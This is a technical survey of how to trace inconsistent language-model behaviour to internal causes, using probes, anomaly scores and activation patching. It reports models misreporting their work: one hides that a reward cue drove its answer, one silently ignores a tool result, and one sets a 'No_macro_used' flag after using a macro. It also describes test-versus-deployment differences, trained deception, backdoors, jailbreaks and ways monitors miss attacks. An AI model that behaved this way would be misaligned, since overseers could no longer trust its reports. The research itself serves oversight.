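# Tracing inconsistent behaviour in language models to its internal source

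## Inconsistent outputs and the parts of a model that could cause them

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such networks, and their answers can depend on details that should not matter. For example, Yang, Li and colleagues found in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion adjustable numbers, can score four times higher under one prompt than under another when naming the opposites of the same list of words.

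A behavioural inconsistency is a difference in a model's behaviour between cases where it should behave alike, or a mismatch between what it says and what it does. A user can reword the prompt, but a developer who wants to fix the problem, or an auditor who has to judge whether it will appear where it would do more harm, needs to know what inside the network caused it. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes while producing an answer, but the numbers are unlabelled, and even a short prompt produces millions of them. Most of the tools for interpreting them come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a network has learned.

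### Five kinds of inconsistency

Four kinds of inconsistency involve a change that should not affect the model's behaviour. The change can be in the wording of the prompt, the random draw that picks each word, the version of the model, or the context around the request. The fifth kind requires no change, because the model's own action contradicts its statement.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a case in GPT-2 small, an old model that is still popular for this kind of research. The model must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Swapping one object phrase for another changed its accuracy by 85 percentage points.

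A model can also contradict itself when given the same prompt more than once. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 security questions to five models, ten times each, and counted a question as consistently answered if the ten answers on the whole supported one another. Llama 4 was consistent on 97.4% of the questions and Qwen 3, the least consistent model, on 89.6%. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 answered in one run that the protocol guarantees both encryption and domain validation, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or above for quality, so an average of quality scores would not have revealed the contradiction.

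Agents use tools to work through a task in many steps. Each step feeds into the prompt for the next, so small differences can grow. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models. Each model's sequence of actions varied between runs on identical inputs, and even the most consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 2.3 distinct sequences. Consistent behaviour correlated with correct answers, though task difficulty confounds that link.

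Run-to-run variation usually comes from sampling, in which the model gives a probability for every possible next word and software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely words, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still return different texts at that setting, partly because servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order can change the rounded sums. In a trial with one Qwen model at temperature 0, a thousand identical requests produced 80 different texts. When the order of additions was held fixed, all thousand texts matched. This kind of variation does not come from anything the model has learned, so it is a good idea to rule it out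 before looking for a source there.

Repeating a query is a stricter test of consistency than paraphrasing it, as *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes, because the prompt, data and configuration all stay fixed. But a model can pass this test and still answer differently when the query is paraphrased. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that had to pick the top 20 genes from one set of experimental results. Given two prompts with nearly the same meaning, models could return a highly stable list for each across runs, but for some models the two lists hardly overlapped.

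Differences between versions of a model come from training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, can change behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) examines a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that then misbehaved on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Such faults can also arise unintentionally. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes harmful responses that appeared in the open OLMo 2 family during a routine stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The OLMo 2 release includes saved copies of the model from before and after that stage, so the two can be compared directly.

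Context can also change a model's answer to an identical request. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number when asked for a random odd number. When the developer's instructions include a line offering a reward for even numbers, it almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. For safety, the most important difference in context is between testing and deployment. If a model behaves well partly because it classifies the situation as a test, its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to how it will behave with real users.

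In the same work, models' statements sometimes did not match their actions. Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. Claude Mythos Preview was told to avoid macros in a script but used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True".

Deciding whether two cases should produce the same output is a judgement about meaning. Two wordings that seem equivalent to a researcher may differ in a way that a careful human reader would also notice. In that case, the model's different answers are not a fault, and there is no faulty part to find.

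### How a transformer turns text into activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The account below follows *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model that matter for a behaviour.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens using multiple attention heads. At each token, a head scores the current and earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights, and brings in a weighted mix of information from those tokens. The feed-forward block processes each token separately and is often described as a memory, in which certain patterns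 in a token's vector trigger certain additions to that vector. The individual units in this block are called neurons.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it. If $x^l$ is the vector at some token on entering layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}, \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $h^l_{\text{attn}}$ is the sum of what the layer's heads write and $h^l_{\text{ffn}}$ is what the feed-forward block writes. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which yields one score per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

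$$p = \text{softmax}(x^{L} W_U)$$

The software picks a token from $p$, appends it to the text, and the whole process runs again for the next one.

An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers in the stream, not counting those computed inside the 1,024 heads and the feed-forward blocks. This is tractable because the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every head and feed-forward block, so a researcher can estimate how much each of them contributed to the word the model produced.

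When a model is run twice on the same prompt, the activations are the same, apart from rounding, until the first token is randomly sampled. Whatever made a bad answer possible in one run was therefore also present in the run that gave a good answer, but that run sampled different tokens. If the two prompts are worded differently, the activations differ from the first token where the wording differs.

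Heads and neurons, the obvious parts to examine, are awkward units of explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's groups, explains that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the activation space instead of its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network meant to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called latents or features, and OpenAI says people can often interpret them.

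### Reading and changing the internals

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so anyone with an account can apply them to a commercial product. White-box methods read or change a model's activations or weights (the numbers set during training). To use them, researchers need access to the model itself, which in practice means they work for the developer, get special access from it, or study a model whose weights are public.

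The logit lens is one of the simplest white-box methods. It treats an intermediate activation $z$ as if it were the final one, computes $\text{softmax}(zW_U)$, and lists the top words. It needs no training. Applied to a head's output, it gives an idea of what that head adds to the residual stream. For example, one head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes to "cities" on a prompt about the capital of Japan and to "companies" on a prompt about who makes a product, which suggests that a head should not be assigned a single role. The lens misses anything the model encodes in a form that does not correspond to words.

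Reading an activation does not establish that it affected the output. For that one has to interfere. Zhang and colleagues put the general recipe in one line:

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

Here $o$ is an internal object, such as a head's output, $\tilde{o}$ is its replacement, and $F$ is a number read from the model's output, such as the score of the correct word. If the replacement changes $F$ a lot, the object mattered for this output. Ablation replaces the object with either zero or its average value. The average is often safer, because zero may be a value the rest of the network never receives in normal use, and damage from an unusual input is easy to mistake for damage from lost information. Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the model. Both methods need a new run for every object tested, so the compute required grows with the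 number of candidates. Researchers therefore often screen candidates with a gradient-based estimate, which takes less compute, and then test the best ones directly.

To steer a model, a researcher picks a direction $v$ in the activation space and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative one weakens it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did both, suppressing a suspect latent in the misaligned model and activating it in a well-behaved one. A recurring difficulty with this kind of evidence is that a direction that can switch a behaviour on is not necessarily the one that switched it on in the original case.

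### What "source" can mean

The "source" of a bad output could mean a component that was active in that run, such as a particular attention head. It could also mean a representation, which is something the activations encode, such as incorrect information about who the user is. Or it could mean the training data that gave the model the component or representation.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the field's questions slightly differently, into those about the influence of input features, of training data and of internal components. They argue that the three research communities use much the same techniques (perturbing something and watching the output, taking gradients, fitting a linear approximation) but communicate too little. Black-box testing can already answer the question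 about input features. In the GPT-2 case, an experimenter can identify the phrase responsible by swapping it, but explaining why it has that effect requires looking inside the model.

Shared techniques do not make the answers interchangeable. Take induction heads, which are probably the best-understood component in transformers. When the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Researchers knew where these heads sit and what they compute well before anyone could point to the training text that produced them, and Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, had to build a separate method to find it. For each training sample $z$ they estimate

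$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

where $\theta_h$ are the head's own weights, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the model's prediction error on the sample, $f$ is a score for how well the head does its copying, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training error. Roughly, the formula estimates how the head's copying would change if the sample counted for a little more in training.

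They then retrained small models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters, to check the estimates. Removing the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, slowed the heads' development, and duplicating those samples sped it up. Doing either with the same number of random samples had no such effect. Much of the influential text was repetitive material like XML and LaTeX code, and some was gibberish, which would have been hard to guess from inspecting the head.

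The heads eventually formed anyway, and reached similar strength whether the influential samples had been doubled or deleted. The data therefore affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed, and there was no single file whose removal would have prevented them. Chen and colleagues ranked the samples for models of up to 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models, so the causal evidence comes from the small ones. Other behaviours can be traced to specific faulty training data. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, decoded activations suggested that the model represented the user as really being a Russian speaker, and a search prompted by that clue found the malformed training examples.

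Each answer also supports a different repair. An engineer who knows the component can ablate it, at the risk of breaking whatever else it does. If the answer is a representation, the engineer can monitor it or steer against it. Developers need the data answer to know what to leave out of the next training run, but it doesn't help with a model already in use.

### What an audit of outputs leaves unexplained

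People first notice most inconsistencies by reading what the model wrote, without any of these tools. In a semantic audit, people or another language model examine what a model's outputs mean to find and describe unwanted behaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one that OpenAI runs on real conversations. A reasoning model reads the conversations and looks in users' responses for signs that the assistant did something wrong, including things nobody had thought to test for.

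An audit of this kind can establish that a behaviour occurs, in what circumstances and how badly it matters, but not which internal cause lies behind it when several would produce the same text. For example, automated auditing of outputs caught Opus 4.6 ignoring surprising tool results, as with the tool that returned 492. The model could have distrusted the tool, hidden the discrepancy on purpose, or worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed internal evidence to choose between these explanations, and it favoured the last. The remedies would differ a good deal. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle the question either, since in the case of the even numbers its written answer left out what seems to have driven that answer.

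White-box methods depend in turn on semantic judgements about the model's outputs. Activations aren't labelled as belonging to right or wrong answers, so someone has to decide which cases are good and which are bad before a white-box method can compare them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, for example, worked on the model's internals but used GPT-5 to grade the completions that steering produced.

### Which comparison is available

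White-box methods mostly work by comparing two cases that share nearly everything and removing what they share, which leaves a short list of possible causes. The choice of method therefore depends largely on which cases the investigator can compare, which the kind of inconsistency often determines.

Two wordings of a prompt produce different activations, so patching can move parts of one run into the other. When two completions are sampled from the same prompt, the activations over the prompt are identical, so there is no difference to patch. Attribution can still identify which latents in those shared activations raised the probability of the bad completion relative to the good one. Model diffing, which compares two models, requires a closely related model without the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing add that the latents that differ most between the two models may not be the ones that cause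 the behaviour. Still, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared a model's internals before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

Sometimes an investigator has only one odd transcript rather than a matched pair. With a stock of ordinary inputs, the investigator can measure how far the odd transcript's activations lie from the usual range. Without one, the investigator can still use methods that translate an activation directly into English, such as the natural language autoencoder. In this method, one model writes a description of the activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt versions recover about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cautions that this score measures how closely the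 vectors match and does not show whether the description is true.

| What there is to compare | Method | What it computes | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, one answered well and one badly | Activation patching | Change in the output when an activation from one run replaces its counterpart in the other | Needs closely matched prompts and a new run for every part tested |
| Two completions of one prompt | Attribution | Gradient-based estimate of how much each latent favoured one completion over the other | An approximation, which needs checking by ablation or steering |
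| Two related models, such as before and after fine-tuning | Model diffing | Differences between the two models' activations on the same text | The largest difference may not be the cause |
| Many normal inputs and one suspect input | Anomaly scores | Distance of the suspect activations from the normal range | An unusual input can get a perfectly good answer |
| A single transcript | Translation of activations into text | A written description of what an activation encodes | Descriptions can contain false details |

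## Detecting unusual activations with probes and anomaly scores

A company that serves a model to millions of people cannot trace the cause of every answer. It can, however, run a small calculation on the activations, which the model computes anyway, to score each answer and flag those with high scores for someone to investigate. The company can build this score without a theory of what went wrong, using either examples of the bad behaviour to find similar cases or enough examples of normal behaviour to show that a new case is unlike them.

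### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe does this with one weighted sum of the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes classify users' requests rather than the model's answers, but the steps for building a probe are the same in both cases.

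The builder starts with labelled examples, here prompts marked 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless request. The model processes each prompt, and the builder saves the activation $x_j$ at every token $j$ from one layer near the middle of the network. Training then looks for a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring the score

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\Big)$$

close to the label on as many examples as possible. Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, $w$ would hold 4,096 weights, one for each number in the residual stream. On a new prompt the software computes $s$ and raises a flag if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

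The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ on a separate set of prompts and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, including many impractical ones. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs containing falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Even a 1% rate means about one false alarm per run for an agent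 that works through a hundred turns.

### Scores that need only normal examples

An anomaly score measures how far a new activation lies from a summary of the activations on a set of trusted examples. It needs no labelled examples of a fault, so researchers can use it to look for faults that have not appeared yet.

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance works badly for this, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance takes the normal spread into account:

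$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the trusted activations, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together.

Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A new activation differs from the average by $(0, 0.5)$, so its Euclidean distance is 0.5. The variances are $1^2 = 1$ and $0.1^2 = 0.01$, which gives

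$$d = \sqrt{\frac{0^2}{1} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01}} = \sqrt{25} = 5$$

A deviation of $(0.5, 0)$ has the same Euclidean distance but a Mahalanobis distance of only 0.5. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve in both coordinates, about 88% of them have a Mahalanobis distance greater than 0.5, and about four in a million have one greater than 5.

*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) used such scores to find odd sentences with an older language model. It explains that, under a Gaussian (bell-curve) model, the negative logarithm of an activation's probability density is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Ranking activations by distance therefore also ranks them by how improbable they are.

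Estimating $\Sigma$ is harder for real activations. For a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few thousand trusted examples cannot determine them all. One solution is to shorten the vector first. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained a probe at each layer, joined the probes' outputs into one short vector per example, and computed the Mahalanobis distance on that vector.

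### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mallen and colleagues wanted to know when to distrust a model whose answers nobody can check. The idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano set out in 2022, is to flag an output that the model produced for unusual internal reasons, even if the output looks fine. For example, a model might work out the answers to easy questions but answer hard ones by guessing what its supervisor would believe. The detector only has to detect that the hard answers come from a different process, without describing either process.

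To test this, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. They trained the detector only on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They used this split because in practice people may only be able to verify answers to the easy questions.

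In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a larger version of the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tried many detectors, each pairing a set of features with a scoring rule. The features could be activations, sparse autoencoder latents, or attribution estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the answer. They scored these with the Mahalanobis distance and several alternatives, such as the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours.

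They also distinguished online from offline detection. An online detector has only the trusted data and must catch the first anomaly it receives. An offline detector can also use the whole unlabelled test set, which suits cleaning up a dataset afterwards. The best offline rule, quantum entropy, uses directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data.

| Detector | Mean AUROC, Mistral 7B | Mean AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
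|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance (online) | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor (online) | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor (online) | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages mix very good results with useless ones. On the arithmetic datasets, the average over all detectors for Llama ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, and some detectors separated Alice from Bob perfectly. On the sentiment task, the average was 0.528, barely better than guessing, although Llama had learned to answer differently for the two names. Some of the other poor scores are weaker evidence against the detectors, because Llama had never properly learned the quirk and there was little to detect.

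Trying more detectors didn't solve the problem because most of them succeeded and failed on the same data. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with a count of sparse-autoencoder latents that had never been active on trusted data. Attribution-based scores were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply joining them to the activations didn't improve results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be good enough for low-stakes use, but that high-stakes use needs better detectors and tests.

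### Perturbing positional encodings

Probes and anomaly scores read a single run of the model. In *Microsaccade Inspired Probing*, Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu (2025) instead disturb the model slightly and measure how it responds. The name comes from microsaccades, the tiny involuntary eye movements people make while looking at a fixed point.

Melo and colleagues disturb a transformer's positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's place in the text. They run the same text through the model twice, adding an extra positional signal made of sine and cosine waves the second time. They then measure how far the next-token probabilities shift and how much each attention head's weights change. A small neural network uses these changes to classify the run as normal or misbehaving. Melo and colleagues expected the changes to differ between the two because lies and attacks may depend on unusual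 patterns of attention.

They tested four kinds of misbehaviour on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and backdoors are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, planted during training.

| Misbehaviour | Datasets | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backdoors | 3 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
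| False answers to factual questions | 3 | 0.52–0.98 | 0.64–1.00 |
| Toxic text | 2 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.81–0.91 |

The accuracy of 0.52, on science questions put to the Qwen model, is little better than chance. Nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which would fit test sets of about 50 examples, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

Melo and colleagues also looked at which heads responded to backdoors in Llama-3.2-3B. The largest differences between normal and backdoored runs were in layers 21 to 23. A classifier using only one head's shift reached an AUROC above 0.70 for several heads in the middle and late layers, but was close to chance for many in the early layers. For toxic text, they found little signal in any particular head.

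The final classifier learns from labelled examples of both classes, although Melo and colleagues describe the method as free of task-specific supervision. This makes the method closer to a probe with unusual inputs than to an anomaly score, and there is no particular reason to expect it to catch a kind of misbehaviour missing from its training data.

### Persona vectors as monitors

Some inconsistencies look like a change of character, as when a model that is normally frank starts to flatter the user. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a monitor for this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). For a trait such as sycophancy, they have the model answer the same questions under two kinds of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.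 The result is a direction $v$, and the monitor is the projection of a new activation $h$ onto it:

$$m = \frac{h^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A developer can compute $m$ at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts writing, to judge whether the answer is likely to show the trait. The method needs a description of the trait but no collection of real incidents. It works best when the prompts differ clearly in how strongly they encourage the trait. It works less well among prompts of the same kind, which is a problem because the shifts a developer most wants to catch early tend to be subtle.

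A monitor's accuracy can also depend on which persona is active. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free-tier users. A probe for lying caught 94% of its denials to business customers and falsely flagged 2% of honest ones. When a free-tier user asked about the same goal, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when it is in its free-tier persona.

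### Probes on new kinds of data

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property its builder intended. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two collections of harmful prompts that the probes had not seen.

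To find out why, they removed the danger from harmful prompts but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified most of them correctly. The probes had learned how people phrase harmful requests. They had also learned some alarming words, and wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of innocent questions like how to kill a Python process.

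Long prompts can also cause probes to miss attacks. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the averaging probe in the formula above missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of ordinary code. The few tokens that matter have little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands. A probe that instead took the highest score from any window of ten tokens missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

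In these cases the activations may well have contained the right information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a probe trained on role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on each new dataset reached 0.87 to 0.95, using only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. So those directions contained the signal, but the original probe weighted the wrong ones. Asking a language model to describe each direction, and keeping only those that seemed to be about deception in general, raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the second insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

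More varied training data helps more reliably. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from almost perfect to an average AUROC of 0.485 when the model had to answer in styles such as pirate talk or slang. A probe trained on four of the styles scored 0.983 on four others. Comparing these two scores overstates the benefit of variety, because Kumar also switched between the two experiments to a layer where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921.

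The strongest evidence in favour of probes comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. They tested the probes on agents instructed to do a job while secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, the software appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tests, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. The probes were still improving at the largest amount of training data. For one of the three largest models, a plain linear probe reached only 0.89, against 0.98 for probes that combined many layers and tokens.

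These results count against the claim that probes generally fail on new data. But the agents were following instructions to misbehave, most of the training data is artificial, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. On eight models with hidden goals, the probability the model assigned to admitting a lie performed about as well as the best kind of probe, with median AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.908 respectively.

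### Why a flag is a weak localisation

The layer and direction that a probe uses may not be the source of the behaviour it detects, because a probe can read information that the model does not use. In *AgentDecept*, for example, the probe detected Gemini's falsifications from the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which had only processed Gemini's transcripts. Whatever the probe found in GLM cannot have caused Gemini's behaviour.

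The layer where a probe works best also tells us little about the source of the behaviour. Kumar estimated the best layer for a deception probe in the 27-billion-parameter model, and the confidence interval ran from layer 9 to layer 61 out of 62. The signal wasn't confined to one direction either. The direction of greatest variation alone gave an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model, and it took ten such directions to get above 0.97 in every model.

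Anomaly scores have a related weakness, because an unusual input can raise the score even when the model processes it in the usual way. In the first quirky datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained Bob, so a detector trained on the normal prompts could succeed just by responding to a new name. When Johnston and colleagues used sixteen names for each type of prompt instead, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on all but one dataset.

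It is also hard to tell what a successful detector is responding to. Johnston and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector for Mistral did slightly better on questions where Bob's faulty rule happens to give the right answer (0.828) than on those where it gives a wrong one (0.790). Mechanistic anomaly detection should catch these cases, where the answer is right but the process that produced it is abnormal. However, the result would look the same if the detector were still responding to some trace of the names.

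The same doubt applies to Kumar's probe. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly, yet the probe scored these as high as the real lies, so it was probably responding to the instruction. Persona vectors come from the same kind of contrast between system prompts and may have the same problem.

Showing that a flagged direction affects the model's behaviour requires an intervention such as ablation, which Yoo and Skapars acknowledge they did not try. Investigators can still use the flags to make a short list of runs worth testing this way. If one of those runs has a near-identical counterpart that went well, an investigator can start swapping activations between the two.

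## Swapping activations between a good run and a bad run

A capable language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If a researcher copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and the answer changes to "Paris", that activation must have carried information that helps decide the answer. Activation patching repeats this copying at many places in the network to locate such information. To trace an inconsistency, an investigator pairs a prompt that the model answers well with a closely matched one that it answers badly.

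Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that are as similar as possible but lead to different behaviour.
2. Run the model on one prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the activation at one site with the stored one. The model computes everything after that site as usual.
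4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the output of the first run.
5. Repeat for every site of interest.

A site can be the residual stream at one layer and token, the output of one attention head or feed-forward block, or something as small as a neuron. Sweeping the residual stream over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes 320 runs for a ten-token prompt, one for each layer and token. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with a coarse sweep like this, then moving to smaller parts.

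The results form a grid of layers and tokens. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the words where the prompts differ, so only a patch at those words can have an effect. After the last layer, only the final token matters, because the model predicts the next word from it. The grid shows at which layers the deciding information moves from the differing words to the final token.

### Restoring a bad run and damaging a good one

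Denoising copies an activation from the good run into the bad run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the good behaviour. Noising copies in the other direction to test whether the good behaviour depends on the activation being replaced. The two methods can give different results for the same part of the model.

Suppose a model answers correctly only if heads A and B both work, and both fail in the bad run. Restoring just one of them doesn't fix the answer, because the other is still wrong, so an investigator who only tried to restore the bad run would miss both heads. Damaging either head in the good run breaks the answer, so this test finds both. Now suppose that either head is enough by itself. Restoring either one repairs the bad run, but damaging just one in the good run has no effect. Real models contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when another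 head stops working.

A patch can also restore the correct answer at a layer far from where the error began. An activation from a late layer of the good run already reflects everything the earlier layers did correctly, so patching it in carries over their work too. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's output repairs the answer, although the head is just as necessary. Researchers separate such steps with path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component.

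### The recovery score

The usual measure of a patch's effect starts from logits, the scores that the model gives each token before softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it so that 0 means no better than the bad run and 1 means as good as the good run:

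$$r = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{bad}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{good}} - \text{LD}_{\text{bad}}}$$

Take an invented case where the logit difference is 4.0 in the good run, -1.0 in the bad run and 2.5 after patching. Then

$$r = \frac{2.5 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.5}{5.0} = 0.70$$

Copying the good activation into the bad run recovered 70% of the gap. Suppose that copying the bad activation into the good run at the same site only lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.5, a loss of 10% of the gap. Patching the site is then nearly enough to fix the bad run, but the good run hardly depends on that site, which suggests that something else in the model carries the same information.

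Other measures would give different recovery scores for the same patch. If the two answers were the only possible ones, the probability of the right answer would be 98% in the good run, 27% in the bad run and 92% after patching, a recovery of 0.92. Measured by accuracy, the recovery would be 1, because the patch changes the answer from wrong to right. Both measures make this one site look more decisive than it is. The logits depend almost linearly on what each component adds to the residual stream, so the logit difference comes closer to measuring each component's contribution.

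Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small on the task from the first section, where the right answer is whichever of two people received something. In the bad runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so a head that suppresses it could lower that average by at most 0.03. Their detector missed one such head when it used probability but found it when it used the logit difference.

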